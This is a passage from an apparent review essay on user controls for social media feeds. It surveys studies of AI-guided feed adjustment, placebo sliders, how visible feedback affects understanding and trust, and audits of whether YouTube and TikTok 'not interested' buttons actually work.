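### Not knowing which control to use

All these designs assume that people know what they want to change. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, object that controls are useless to people who don't know "which knob to turn". They interviewed twelve daily users of Chinese feed apps who had all noticed their feeds becoming repetitive. Nine wanted something different but could not say what, and one described opening the search bar and staring at it.

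Xie and Qi, who list email addresses at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, built a system called RED-REC for people in this position. After the user scrolls past about twenty posts, a button appears. If she taps it, an AI model describes her feed, for example as 75% food and fashion, and offers three or four changes. It asks at most one more question and then replaces 20–30% of the posts at each refresh.

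They tested it in a laboratory with 28 people, using feeds in which about 80% of the posts came from two or three of fourteen categories. Everyone tried a plain feed and a feed with search. Half then used RED-REC, and half used a chat box with the same AI model, which displayed "How can I help you?" and did nothing more until the person replied. In fifteen minutes, people with RED-REC looked at posts from an average of 7.4 categories, compared with 4.1 for those with the chat box. Seven of the fourteen people with the chat box had not opened it after five minutes. Of those seven, four said they didn't know what to say, and three had not noticed the icon.

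Although the AI spoke first in RED-REC, users did not report feeling less in control. They rated their control at 5.14 out of 7, compared with 4.89 in the chat group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their sense of agency was clearly higher, at 5.43 compared with 4.07. With only fourteen people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in perceived control. RED-REC also combined a description of the feed, ready-made options and gradual changes, so we can't tell which of these helped most.

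This is a good objection to menus of settings and empty text boxes. But RED-REC's opening description is itself a seam, and for some people it made the control usable. One participant already knew that the feed was repetitive, but said that after seeing the percentage, "I knew exactly what I wanted to change." Disclosure can therefore help people choose a control as well as see what it did. The ready-made modes in Wu and colleagues' mock-up address the same problem, and seven of the 19 participants thought such presets were easier to start with than building a mode from scratch.

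Ready-made options also give the platform more influence over what people ask for. A company could offer only changes that suit its business, and users might never think of the others. People may also accept the system's descriptions of them too readily. When RED-REC told one person that they tended to pause on travel posts, the person replied that they hadn't noticed this. That description may have been right, but Bauer and Gill's experiment suggests that a wrong one could sway people too.

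### Would more control cost people self-discovery?

Brown worries about people who know exactly what to ask for, because he thinks people come to know themselves partly through what others recommend to them. He thinks an algorithm can sometimes make these recommendations too. His example is Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". If both services had first asked what she wanted and then supplied only that, she would probably never have seen these recommendations.

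He replies that the danger depends on the kind of control. A system that follows an instruction to show ten random cooking articles a day doesn't need to compare the user with anyone else, so it can't reveal an unexpected resemblance. Other controls still use such comparisons and can make them visible. Brown suggests a survey question that tells a user she often engages with posts popular among LGBTQ+ people and asks whether she would like more.

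By this reasoning, a slider is less risky than a system that does only what users type. Doubling the friends weight in the three-post example changes the order but leaves every post in the feed. The Adventure slider could bring more surprises than a normal feed. We don't know how often recommendations lead to discoveries like House's. Brown notes that many users see little value in the controls platforms already offer. For now, few people are likely to control their feeds tightly enough to keep out everything unexpected.

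Another of Brown's examples shows how people can also learn false things about themselves from a feed. Farah, an invented character, sees herself as a progressive Muslim but keeps getting posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and limits contact with her conservative relatives. The system chose the posts mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population. An icon showing that the posts were chosen mostly from demographic data might have made her doubt her conclusion. Wu and colleagues' version of the icon would not have settled the matter, because it groups location with age and gender.

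A more specific explanation could bring back the unease some people felt about targeted advertising. Brown's survey question states an inference about the user's sexuality, which the user may never have discussed with anyone. House might have welcomed it, but someone whose parents can see her screen might not.

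## Does visible feedback improve understanding and trust?

The tools in the last section depend on the prediction that people who change a feed and see the result will understand it better and have better grounds for trusting it. The ratings Wu and colleagues collected can't test this, because their sliders didn't change anything. A proper test needs people to act on a working or simulated system and then see, or at least hear about, an effect. Researchers have run several such experiments since 2012, mostly with music, films and small artificial tasks, which are easier to hold constant than a social media feed.

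Some of these experiments test understanding, for example by asking people which action would produce a certain result. Others ask people to rate how well they understand the system. Ratings are useful because someone who feels lost may give up on a control, but they can rise while a person's idea of the system stays wrong.

### Music and film recommenders

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, used both kinds of measure. They built AuPair, an internet radio service that chose songs from a library of more than 36,000. A listener started a station by naming an artist and then steered it, for instance by complaining that a song was too mellow or banning music from the 1980s. Sixty-two people used it over five days. Only one reported any familiarity with computer science.

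Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. Thirty of them, chosen at random, had another 15 minutes on how AuPair worked, including how it used the words people wrote about artists to decide which artists were similar. On the first and last days, all the listeners answered six questions. Each question gave a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and four actions that might achieve it. A right answer counted as +1 and a wrong one as −1, multiplied by the person's confidence from 1 to 4, so total scores could run from −24 to +24.

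Listeners who had received the extra 15 minutes scored clearly higher on both the first day and the fifth. But neither group's average changed significantly in between, so the test detected no learning from several days of adjusting a station and hearing the results.

The untaught listeners nevertheless became more confident in their own account of the system. Their average self-rated confidence rose from 4.5 out of 7 at the start to 5.25 at the end, when the taught group averaged 5.3. A questionnaire given only on the last day would have suggested that both groups understood AuPair equally well.

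AuPair may have been hard to learn from. It didn't explain its choices, and a listener who had just banned the 1980s heard one song at a time, any of which might have played without the ban. Kulesza and colleagues mention research in which people did learn the main features of gesture-recognition software by using it repeatedly. That may have been easier because people can repeat a gesture and compare the responses immediately.

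The taught group understood the system better but was not significantly more satisfied with its playlists. Across both groups, people whose test scores improved most were more likely to feel that adjusting the station had been worth the effort, but score improvement explained only about 7% of the differences in how people felt about this.

Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues (2012), in *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders*, separately tested the effects of seeing how recommendations are chosen and of controlling that choice. Their system, TasteWeights, recommended ten bands or artists to each of 267 American Facebook users, based on what their friends liked. Some users first adjusted how much each of their own favourite bands should count, some adjusted how much each friend should count, and others adjusted nothing. They then saw either a plain list of recommendations or a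 graph linking their own bands to their friends and their friends to the recommended bands.

Both the graph and the controls made people agree more with statements such as "The recommendation process is clear to me." Weighting friends raised agreement by 0.58 standard deviations compared with no control, a moderate effect. Weighting bands raised it by 0.39, which narrowly missed statistical significance. People who felt they understood the system also felt more in control of it, and those who felt in control tended to rate the recommendations higher and be more satisfied.

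The TasteWeights study didn't test whether participants actually understood the system. Those who had weighted their friends rated their understanding higher than those who had adjusted nothing, even though they spent about 23 seconds less examining the results. They may have already learned something about the process by setting the weights, or only felt that they had. Given the AuPair result, it would be rash to assume that they had learned something.

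Harper's *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations* summarises a 2015 experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. The experiment let users make their recommendations more or less popular. Most wanted better-known films, and a minority wanted more obscure ones. Some wanted no change, while others wanted completely different films at the top. These findings concern preferences, but they suggest that the benefit of watching a slider work will vary a good deal, since some people don't want to move it.

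### Being told that feedback counts

The simplest way to show users that their feedback had an effect is to tell them. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested what such an announcement does when nothing else changes. They asked 107 online workers to check a system that seemed to find human faces in photographs, but whose answers the researchers had prepared by hand. In each of three rounds, the system got 24 of 30 images right (80%).

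The experiment varied how participants gave feedback and what they were told it was for. Some participants only marked each of the system's answers right or wrong, while others also corrected mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones around faces. Separately, the researchers told some participants that their feedback would go to the research team for quality control, and told others that the system would use it to update itself between rounds. Those told about the updates had to wait 45 seconds each time while the system supposedly updated.

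Telling people that the system was learning from them made no significant difference to their estimates of its accuracy, their view of how it had changed, or their trust in it. Trust here meant agreement with three statements, such as "The system performs reliably."

The announcement might have had more effect if it had been more convincing, since many participants seem not to have firmly believed it. Those who had heard it averaged 4.71 on a seven-point scale when asked whether the system correctly used their feedback. If their answers followed a bell curve, more than four in ten were neutral or disagreed. *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023) notes, in its review of earlier research, that people value control for reaching their goals but may suspect that it is an illusion.

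Two of the four groups also came from the team's 2020 study, and the researchers recruited the other two later. This does little to weaken the main comparisons, because each side included one old group and one new group. That was true both when comparing people who heard that the system was learning with people who did not, and when comparing people who drew boxes with people who only marked answers.

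People who corrected mistakes by drawing boxes thought the system had changed for the worse, compared with people who only marked answers. The effect was small, accounting for only about 4% of the differences in their ratings. This experiment found no significant difference in trust, although the paper's abstract says that giving feedback lowered it. The 2020 study did find lower trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember errors better when they have spent time fixing them. If so, someone who spends an evening pressing "not interested" could end up with a lower opinion of the feed, even if the button works.

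Their other two experiments used text. The system classified textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. To give it visible flaws, the researchers reversed the values of three words, so that "hardware", for example, counted towards history. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the subject and rated the words, and others also chose better words. The system was again right 80% of the time and never learned anything, although the researchers told everyone who gave feedback that it would.

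Neither experiment found that the kind of feedback affected trust or estimates of accuracy. But participants in every group thought the system was improving, including those who gave no feedback and had no reason to expect any change. This perceived improvement was strong among the 144 online workers in the first text experiment. It was weaker but clear among the 94 computing students in the second, where the researchers varied the order of the passages to make sure that easy ones at the end didn't cause it.

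If people can see progress in a system that never changes, a user's report that their feed improved after they adjusted a control is weak evidence that the control did anything.

Feeds are probably more like the text task than the face task. People can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most or which posts belong at the top, but not about whether a box contains a face. Honeycutt and colleagues think this difference explains why opinions fell in the face task and rose in the text task. They didn't vary it directly, however, and only the text system gave reasons for its decisions, which may have made people more generous. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that participants came to accept the system's reasoning as they spent more time with it.

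### The clearest display and the most useful one

Honeycutt's participants had no real change to detect, but *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) asked people to judge real changes to a system, some of them harmful. The system was a software agent that collected coloured balls on a small board. It earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every move.

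In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent play and pointed out the moves it should have made. The system then picked, from a set of already trained agents, the one that agreed best with the participant's corrections so far. That agent could fit the corrections and still play worse elsewhere. Among people who received every update automatically, about 65% of updates improved the agent's average score across 18 test boards.

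The researchers divided 280 people into four groups. One group only read that the agent had been updated. The other three watched the old and new agents play side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups saw the board its members had just corrected, another saw a board picked at random, and the third saw the board on which the agents' scores differed most.

The most interesting comparison is between people who saw the same board again and people who saw the board with the biggest difference.

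| | Same board | Biggest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of how well the display showed the effect of their feedback (out of 7) | 5.06 | 4.55 |
| Correct choice on the board they had corrected, when the update helped | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Correct choice across all 18 boards, when the update did harm | 42.0% | 72.7% |

People who saw the same board felt they could see what their feedback had done. They were partly right, since they were good at recognising an improvement in the situation they had corrected. But when an update made the agent worse overall, they chose correctly only 42% of the time, less often than the 50% expected from guessing, even though the researchers had told them in advance that updates could do harm.

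The display with the biggest difference also helped people decide when to trust the agent. At the end, participants chose whether they or their agent would play a final round for a cash bonus. The group that saw this display chose the agent most often, though its lead was statistically significant only over the group that saw random boards. It was also the only group in which people who chose the agent had significantly better agents than people who chose to play themselves. This matters more than an overall increase in trust, because some agents were not good enough to rely on.

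Reloading a feed after a user presses "not interested" under a cooking video is like replaying the same board. The video is gone, so the button appears to work. But if the system has also pushed down posts by a friend who runs a bakery, the reloaded page may not reveal it, especially if the friend hasn't posted that day. A display built on contrast would search many possible posts and show the user that her friend's posts about bread now rank lower.

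*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a similar idea for recommenders, a 2020 proposal by Schnabel and colleagues for an interface that highlights which items a control would add to the feed and which it would remove. Choosing the most informative items would be harder for a feed than for the game, because the game has a points system to determine which board shows the largest difference, while a feed has no agreed score. A designer might show the posts that would move furthest up or down. That would reveal the missing bread but could also fill the display with posts the user doesn't care about.

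### Two trials in daily use

A laboratory task lasts minutes, but people may take longer to learn how a recommender responds to them. In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) followed 22 people in six countries for 53 days as they used a film recommender that kept their viewing histories on their own devices. They could switch at any time between a personalised ranking and one in which 60% of the films came from a wider range of genres, and see the list change. They could also ask why the system had recommended a film or tell it not to recommend that film again.

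The participants used the controls. They changed settings 248 times, or about 11 times each, and told the system at least 79 times not to recommend something again. Their average satisfaction was 3.93 out of 5. They clicked on 65.4% of recommendations in the personalised mode and 62.1% in the more varied one, which Slokom and Bellogin take as a preference for personalisation. The gap is too small to be good evidence of that. Even if the trial's 1,867 recommendations were split evenly between the modes and every click were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

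Slokom and Bellogin also conclude that control increases trust and that people understand how their actions affect recommendations when feedback is immediate. The trial gives little support for either claim. The paper reports no measure of trust, no test of understanding, and no comparison group that used the same recommender without the controls or with slower feedback. The evidence is participants' comments. For example, one said that turning on learning from their viewing history had made the recommendations clearer, and another saw "already a noticeable improvement" in the second session. The improvement may have been real, since the recommender was learning, but Honeycutt's participants made similar comments about a system that was not learning.

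People may also struggle to judge a change they asked for. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* cites a 2021 study by Loecherbach in which users controlled how diverse their feed was. The study found no correlation between the feed's actual diversity and how diverse users thought it was.

In *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that hid unwanted posts on Xiaohongshu and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. A user could complain about a post in ordinary language, and an AI model would turn the complaint into a rule for the user to approve or edit. Each time the system hid a post, it recorded a reason for users to inspect. If the user appealed, it proposed an exception, such as one for clearly satirical posts.

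Nineteen people used the extension for seven days, and it processed more than 66,000 posts and hid 5,103. They rated their ability to correct and control it at 6.32 out of 7, 2.84 points above their rating for the platforms' own "not interested" buttons. At least 16 reported feeling empowered, and one said the extension had changed their distrust of the black box because "I can actually view and modify the rules".

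The participants were comparing a new tool they had agreed to install for a paid study with buttons that had annoyed them for years. There was no control group, and nobody tested whether participants could predict what the extension would hide. Zhang and colleagues estimated from users' behaviour that 96% of the hidden posts deserved to be hidden, but they counted a decision as correct whenever nobody appealed, and people can't appeal against decisions they never look at. They report that a random check after the trial supported their estimate. On a separate set of 473 deliberately confusing posts, the system blocked 132, of which only 80 (61%) deserved it. The harder posts explain at least part of the gap.

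The extension also had a slider whose visible effect was slightly misleading. Users could give a topic more weight in their profile, but the adjustment then shrank by 35% at each step so that a passing mood wouldn't shape the feed forever. An adjustment of 0.40 would fall to 0.26 after one step and 0.11 after three. Someone who had watched the topic grow on the screen could easily assume it would stay that way.

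The reasons were most useful for finding faults. Users created 746 rules in total, and one of them produced 43% of all appeals. Because the system recorded which rule had hidden each post, the researchers could trace those appeals to the rule and fix it. On an ordinary platform, the same people would have known only that something they wanted was missing.

### Trust that follows accuracy

If a control works, the recommendations should get better, and people may trust them more for that reason alone. Honeycutt and colleagues point out that many earlier studies can't separate the effect of giving feedback from the effect of using an improved system. Both field trials have the same problem.

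*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025) shows how strongly accuracy can affect trust. The 30 participants had no controls, and each used three music recommenders, which were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. Before every ten-second excerpt, the recommender predicted whether the person would like it. The participants had rated the songs beforehand, so they could tell almost at once whether the prediction was right. After every tenth song, they rated their trust in the recommender from 1 to 9.

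Participants trusted the 80% recommender most and the 20% recommender least. These differences were present at the first rating, after ten songs, and trust in each recommender then stayed roughly level. So people can quickly form a sensible opinion of a recommender, without an explanation or a slider, if they can see how often it is right.

The least trusted recommender was also informative, because one that is wrong 80% of the time is as useful as one that is right 80% of the time if you reverse its predictions. Based on a model that Cheung and colleagues fitted to the participants' song ratings, participants seem to have learned to do this without being told, coming to expect more pleasure after a "dislike" prediction than after a "like". They had in a sense understood the system while still distrusting it, which seems reasonable. As with Kizilcec's disappointed learners, their low trust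 is not evidence that disclosure failed.

Predictions also changed how people heard the music, which complicates matters for feeds. When a recommender predicted that someone would dislike a song they had previously liked, their rating fell by an average of 0.78 points on the nine-point scale. When it predicted that they would like a song they had disliked, their rating rose by an average of 0.55. For individual songs, a "dislike" prediction lowered ratings more when it came from the most accurate recommender than when it came from the least accurate. A label such as "chosen because you like jazz" may therefore make a post seem slightly better chosen than it is, particularly if users already have some trust in the feed.

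### Which outcomes improved, and for whom

The table lists what each experiment found when people acted on a system. "Tested" means the researchers compared people's answers or choices with the system's real behaviour.

| Experiment | People | Tested understanding | Reported understanding or control | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | 62 | No significant change after five days of use | Untaught listeners' confidence rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7 | Not measured |
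| Knijnenburg and colleagues | 267 | Not tested | Understanding rose by 0.39 to 0.58 of a standard deviation with control | Not measured |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, faces | 107 | Estimates of accuracy no better when told of updates | Not measured | No significant difference |
| Solomon and colleagues | 280 | 72.7% against 42.0% correct on harmful updates | 4.55 against 5.06 out of 7 for seeing the effect of feedback | More often placed in better agents |
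| Slokom and Bellogin | 22 | Not tested | Favourable comments | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues | 19 | Not tested | Control 2.84 points higher out of 7 | Favourable comments |

The largest gains were self-reported, and they came from the smallest and least controlled study. Where researchers tested understanding, it improved when someone had chosen what to show people, either a short lesson or a revealing comparison. Letting people use the system and watch it respond was not enough to improve their understanding. These results fit the argument for seams better than the argument for control alone, because a seam is also something a designer has chosen for people to notice.

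The AuPair lesson worked even for people with almost no background in computing, but a researcher taught it in person, with slides and demonstrations, to people who were paid $40. Few people would sit through a 15-minute lesson to use a feed. In the TasteWeights experiment, people who already knew about recommenders found the system easier to understand, while people who knew a lot about music felt less in control. Knijnenburg and colleagues suggest that weighting whole bands is too crude for experts, who may love one of a band's albums and hate another. A few sliders may likewise be least satisfying to the people who most want to steer their feed.

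### Instant against delayed feedback

None of these experiments shows that immediate feedback works better than delayed feedback. AuPair responded to everyone in real time. All of Honeycutt's participants who expected an update waited the same 45 seconds for it, and Solomon's participants saw each comparison right after their corrections. The original TasteWeights let people move a weight and watch the graph change, but Knijnenburg and colleagues split this into two stages to measure control and inspection separately, and left the fully interactive version for later work.

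The case for fast feedback is therefore based mainly on reasoning and on users' stated preferences. One Mastodon user, for example, preferred Braids.social because its feed changed at once. The argument is that a slow response is hard to trace to its cause. This is reasonable, but much of the difficulty comes from other changes during the wait. A system could save the old list and later show it beside the new one, with everything else held constant, and the user might learn just as much as from an immediate response.

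An experiment could separate the two by giving everyone the same slider and the same fixed set of posts. One group would see the new order within a second, and the other would see the same before-and-after comparison the next day. Both groups would then predict how the ranker would order posts they hadn't seen. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, the researchers would need about 64 people in each group, or 128 in all, which is fewer than half the number who took part in the TasteWeights experiment.

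Immediate feedback might be worse than delayed feedback for spotting harmful updates. A feed can most quickly show what has happened to the posts already on the screen. Solomon's participants found this kind of display clearest, but it left them worse than chance at spotting a harmful update. A slower system could collect cases from several days and pick out the ones that differed most, but by then the user might have forgotten which slider she had moved.

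## Feeling in control and being in control

Many of the favourable results come from questionnaires in which people rated their own understanding or control. Ratings of perceived control are good evidence for a slider only if they rise when the slider works and don't rise when it has no effect. Researchers have tested this with placebo controls, which can make users feel better about a system without performing their labelled function.

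### A slider that shuffled the feed

In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro, Eslami and colleagues (2018) ran two paired studies of a feed control, one with interviews and one online. Participants saw a Twitter feed, ten posts at a time, next to an unexplained slider labelled "Popularity". In one version the slider picked posts by how popular they were, and in another it picked them at random.

People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), the random slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, compared with no slider.

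When the posts didn't match what people had asked for, they often blamed themselves, whether the slider was real or random, and so had no reason to rate the control lower. People in the advertising study who blamed themselves for giving Facebook poor data reasoned in much the same way. The slider users also found it easy to explain how a surprising post fitted the setting after all.

Users may also like having settings without relying on them. In the dissertation *Configuration and control in social media systems*, Vaccaro (2020) found that settings raised satisfaction whether or not they worked, but that users described improvising to get what they wanted from their feeds instead of using the settings.

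### A much smaller effect on a second try

Hsu's team, which included Vaccaro, tested the slider again on 762 American adults, who each browsed a Twitter feed for one minute. The team randomly gave them a working slider, a random slider, no setting, or a button that only swapped the first two threads in the feed. This time the groups were almost equally satisfied, with no two differing by more than about 0.13 of a point on a seven-point scale. Follow-up experiments with Twitter users, including 123 people browsing their own feeds, also found only small differences.

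Only about 30% of the people with a slider in the main experiment ever moved it. Those who did felt slightly more in control, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. Among users of the random slider, the estimated chance of a high control rating rose from 8% to 12%. The working slider did no better than the random one, so a researcher could not have told from the ratings alone which group had real control.

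Hsu and colleagues included the swap button to test whether people simply enjoy clicking on things. Neither the button nor shuffling the feed without telling anyone made a practical difference to satisfaction. They therefore favour a different explanation, that people expect a popularity slider to improve the feed and then notice the posts that confirm that expectation. This is the best explanation left, but it hasn't been demonstrated, because they didn't measure expectations out of concern that asking about them can change them.

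The 2018 slider may also have been less of a placebo than it looked. Participants saw ten posts at a time, so even moving the random slider gave them new posts. In the later experiments, participants could get new posts by scrolling.

Other research suggests that choice alone does not easily give people a false sense of control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they preferred unless it did make that outcome more likely. By contrast, in *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed all participants the same posts from a fictional platform and offered half the participants a filter. Those offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform. But those who chose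 to use it rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who were never offered it, perhaps because they expected the filter to have removed the worst posts.

### What this does to the questionnaires

A placebo effect of between almost nothing and one point doesn't explain all the favourable ratings in the last two sections. It is probably too small to explain the rise of nearly three points in perceived control with Zhang and colleagues' browser extension, though the two scales measure different things. The smaller gain in reported understanding from TasteWeights could more easily be a placebo effect.

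To separate a placebo effect from a real one, a study needs a group of users whose controls do nothing useful. None of the studies of sliders and badges described earlier had such a group. Honeycutt's experiments come closest, because the system's accuracy never changed.

In the follow-up experiments, people who had a slider but never touched it agreed more with "I felt in control" than people who had none, but they didn't enjoy the feed more. Hsu and colleagues suggest that these people meant they could have changed the feed, while those who used the slider meant they had changed it. Both readings are sensible, so a researcher interested in the second has to ask about it separately.

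### Why fifty posts can't settle it

Users might be expected to catch a useless button by watching their feed. Simple probability shows how hard this is when the effect is modest. Suppose an unwanted topic makes up 10% of posts, and a button cuts it to 7%. If each post is an independent draw, the chance that a user who views 50 posts sees three or fewer on the topic is

P(3 or fewer) = Σ C(50, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 3

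where p is the topic's share of the feed and C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k posts out of 50.

| | Button does nothing (p = 0.10) | Button works (p = 0.07) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unwanted posts in 50 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Chance of three or fewer | 25% | 53% |
| Chance of four or more | 75% | 47% |

A quarter of the people whose button does nothing will have an encouraging session, and almost half of the people whose button works will have a discouraging one. Someone who began by giving the button even odds of working should raise that to only 68% after an encouraging session and lower it to 38% after a discouraging one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard, they would have to count about 1,350 posts before pressing the button and the same number afterwards, and the feed would have to stay the same in every other way.

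People also tend to press the button when they are fed up, which makes it harder to tell whether it works. If a user presses it after an unlucky session with eight unwanted posts, there is an 88% chance that her next 50 posts will include fewer than eight, even if the button does nothing, and she will probably conclude that it worked.

Most people would notice a large effect, though. If a button cut a topic from 30% of the feed to 5%, the average session of 50 posts would contain two or three unwanted posts instead of 15. The strength of real buttons therefore matters a good deal.

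### Three audits of real buttons

The largest test is reported in the Mozilla Foundation's *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022). In it, 22,722 volunteers shared data on their YouTube use, and 2,757 answered a survey about how much control they felt they had. Volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every recommended video. When someone clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, chosen at random for each user. This let the researchers compare YouTube's buttons without people's beliefs about each one affecting the results.

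YouTube's feedback buttons did little to stop unwanted recommendations. "Not interested" prevented 11% of them and "Dislike" 12%, according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. Screen Rant, covering the same study of more than half a billion recommendations, reported that "Don't recommend channel" worked best, at 43%. Participants did not feel in control either, so perceived and actual control were both low in this study.

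Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different answer using 140 automated accounts, of which 139 ran successfully. Each account watched 40 videos, for up to 30 minutes each, on one of four topics (the alt-right, criticism of religion, the American political left or the political right). It then made 40 attempts to get rid of the topic, using the same method each time. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and beside a playing video before and after these attempts.

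On the homepage, "Not interested" reduced the topic by an average of 88%. For accounts that had watched videos criticising religion, for example, it fell from 42% of recommendations to 2%. Deleting videos from the watch history reduced the topic by an average of 77%, and "Don't recommend channel" by 49%. For accounts that only refreshed the page, the topic grew by an average of 32%. No method had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video, so someone could clear the topic from her homepage and still see it whenever she watched something.

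In the newest of the three audits, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a way to clone TikTok accounts. They recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok as it watched and skipped videos, then replayed it from new accounts so that TikTok treated those accounts as having the same history. They could then make the clones behave differently and compare the results, which measures actual control about as directly as an outsider can.

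In their first test, all the clones had a history of watching cooking videos. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching it, 16% for clones that skipped it, and 4.75% for clones that marked it "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no interest in cooking. The team then compared skipping with pressing "Not Interested" again in fifteen runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, and pressing the button reduced the topic significantly more in ten of them.

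The effect did not always last. After 200 videos, some clones stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. The topic came back in 11 of 15 runs for clones that had only skipped videos, meaning that they saw significantly more of it than clones that kept skipping. It came back in five runs for clones that had used the button. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse and worry about people trying to stay away from gambling. For cooking, it seems closer to what a user would want, since someone who starts watching recipes again has presumably changed her mind.

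### Why the numbers differ so much

YouTube's "Not interested" button scored 11% in one study and 88% in another, only about two months apart. YouTube may have changed in between, but differences in method explain the gap better.

| Audit | Who pressed | Button | What counted as unwanted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricks and McCrosky | Real YouTube users | "Not interested" | Videos like the ones rejected | 11% |
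| Ricks and McCrosky | Real YouTube users | "Don't recommend channel" | Videos like the ones rejected | 43% |
| Liu and colleagues | Automated YouTube accounts | "Not interested" | Videos from any channel on the topic | 88% |
| Liu and colleagues | Automated YouTube accounts | "Don't recommend channel" | Videos from any channel on the topic | 49% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Automated TikTok accounts | "Not Interested" | Videos an AI model classed as cooking | 84% |

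Automated accounts repeatedly reject one topic and never click on it again, whereas real people press a button occasionally, about many topics, and may watch a similar video an hour later. Mozilla's volunteers could also press YouTube's own buttons, which blurred the comparison. The automated audits therefore show roughly what a button can do for a very persistent user, while Mozilla's figures are closer to what people get from it in ordinary use.

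The definition of an unwanted video matters just as much. After Mozilla published its results, a YouTube spokesperson objected that the tools were never meant to block a whole topic, only a particular video or channel, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. Results from the automated accounts support this for the "Don't recommend channel" button. After the accounts used it, at most 2% of their homepage came from channels they had rejected, but 16–24% still came from other channels on the same topic. The button therefore does almost exactly what its label says, but looks only half-effective to users who hoped it would block the whole topic.

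Liu's team also surveyed 300 American YouTube users, 44% of whom had not known that "Not interested" existed. Those who had used "Don't recommend channel" against unwanted videos rated its effectiveness at 4.10 out of 5, while those who had used "Not interested" gave it 3.42, even though the audit found "Not interested" more effective. Users may misjudge the two buttons because a missing channel is easier to notice than a topic that appears less often.

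Even a button that does well in an audit can disappoint people. If 4.75% of a TikTok user's feed is still about cooking after she uses the button, she will see nine or ten cooking videos in every 200 she watches. The button can erase the interest TikTok had inferred and return her to something like a newcomer's feed, but newcomers get cooking videos too. Kaplan and colleagues similarly argue that when users say the button does nothing, it may have had a real effect that was smaller than they expected.

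### How people explain a button that seems to fail

*Why Social Media Users Press “Not Interested”* (Hong, 2025), a master's thesis from the Korean university KAIST, describes such disappointment from the user's side. Hong interviewed 28 people who had pressed the button on Instagram more than twelve times in a year. Instagram keeps a list of the posts each user has marked, so participants could review their history instead of relying on memory.

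Many said that the button didn't work or worked only sometimes, but few blamed Instagram. Some thought they had cancelled out their own request by watching a video to the end before rejecting it, and two tried to avoid showing any interest in posts they disliked. Others believed they hadn't pressed the button often enough. One guessed that it might take five presses on the same kind of post, and another sometimes scrolled through the feed looking for posts to reject, thinking, "I want to beat the algorithm". One person thought they kept getting cheerleader videos because they liked baseball. Seven people thought there were too many similar posts for Instagram to hold back, and only a handful suspected that the company didn't care.

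Any of these theories could be right, and the users had no way to find out. The TikTok audit casts some doubt on the first, at least for that platform, because its accounts watched each cooking video before marking it and the topic still shrank to 4.75%. The belief in repeated pressing is harder to dismiss because the automated accounts did so well with dozens of presses. But it also leads people to respond to every failure by trying harder, much as Vaccaro's participants blamed themselves for a slider that was random.

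The people interviewed also differed in what they needed a button to do. Some wanted a kind of post gone for good, such as reminders of a former partner or of college entrance exams. Others didn't mind dance challenges but wanted fewer of them. One participant rejected craft videos that they enjoyed watching but regretted afterwards. Some feared that a friend glancing at the screen would take a suggestive post as a sign of their tastes, so for them even one post at the wrong moment was a failure. A cut from 10% to 7% might satisfy someone tired of dance challenges but be useless to someone who wants no reminders of a former partner.

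Hong recruited frequent users, largely through Korean university communities, so the thesis can't show how common these beliefs are. The sample leaves out people who quickly gave up on the button, and they may be less forgiving.

### Better buttons, same feed

A very large test at Meta separated the appeal of a control from its effect. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI model reads a post and offers buttons tailored to it, naming a sub-topic or style the user might want less of. The older buttons offered fixed reasons such as "spam". When users saw both kinds, they chose the new ones 76% of the time.

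The buttons are only half of the system. The other half stores what users ask for as a written profile and adjusts the ranking to fit:

final score = α × (match with the profile) + (1 − α) × (predicted engagement)

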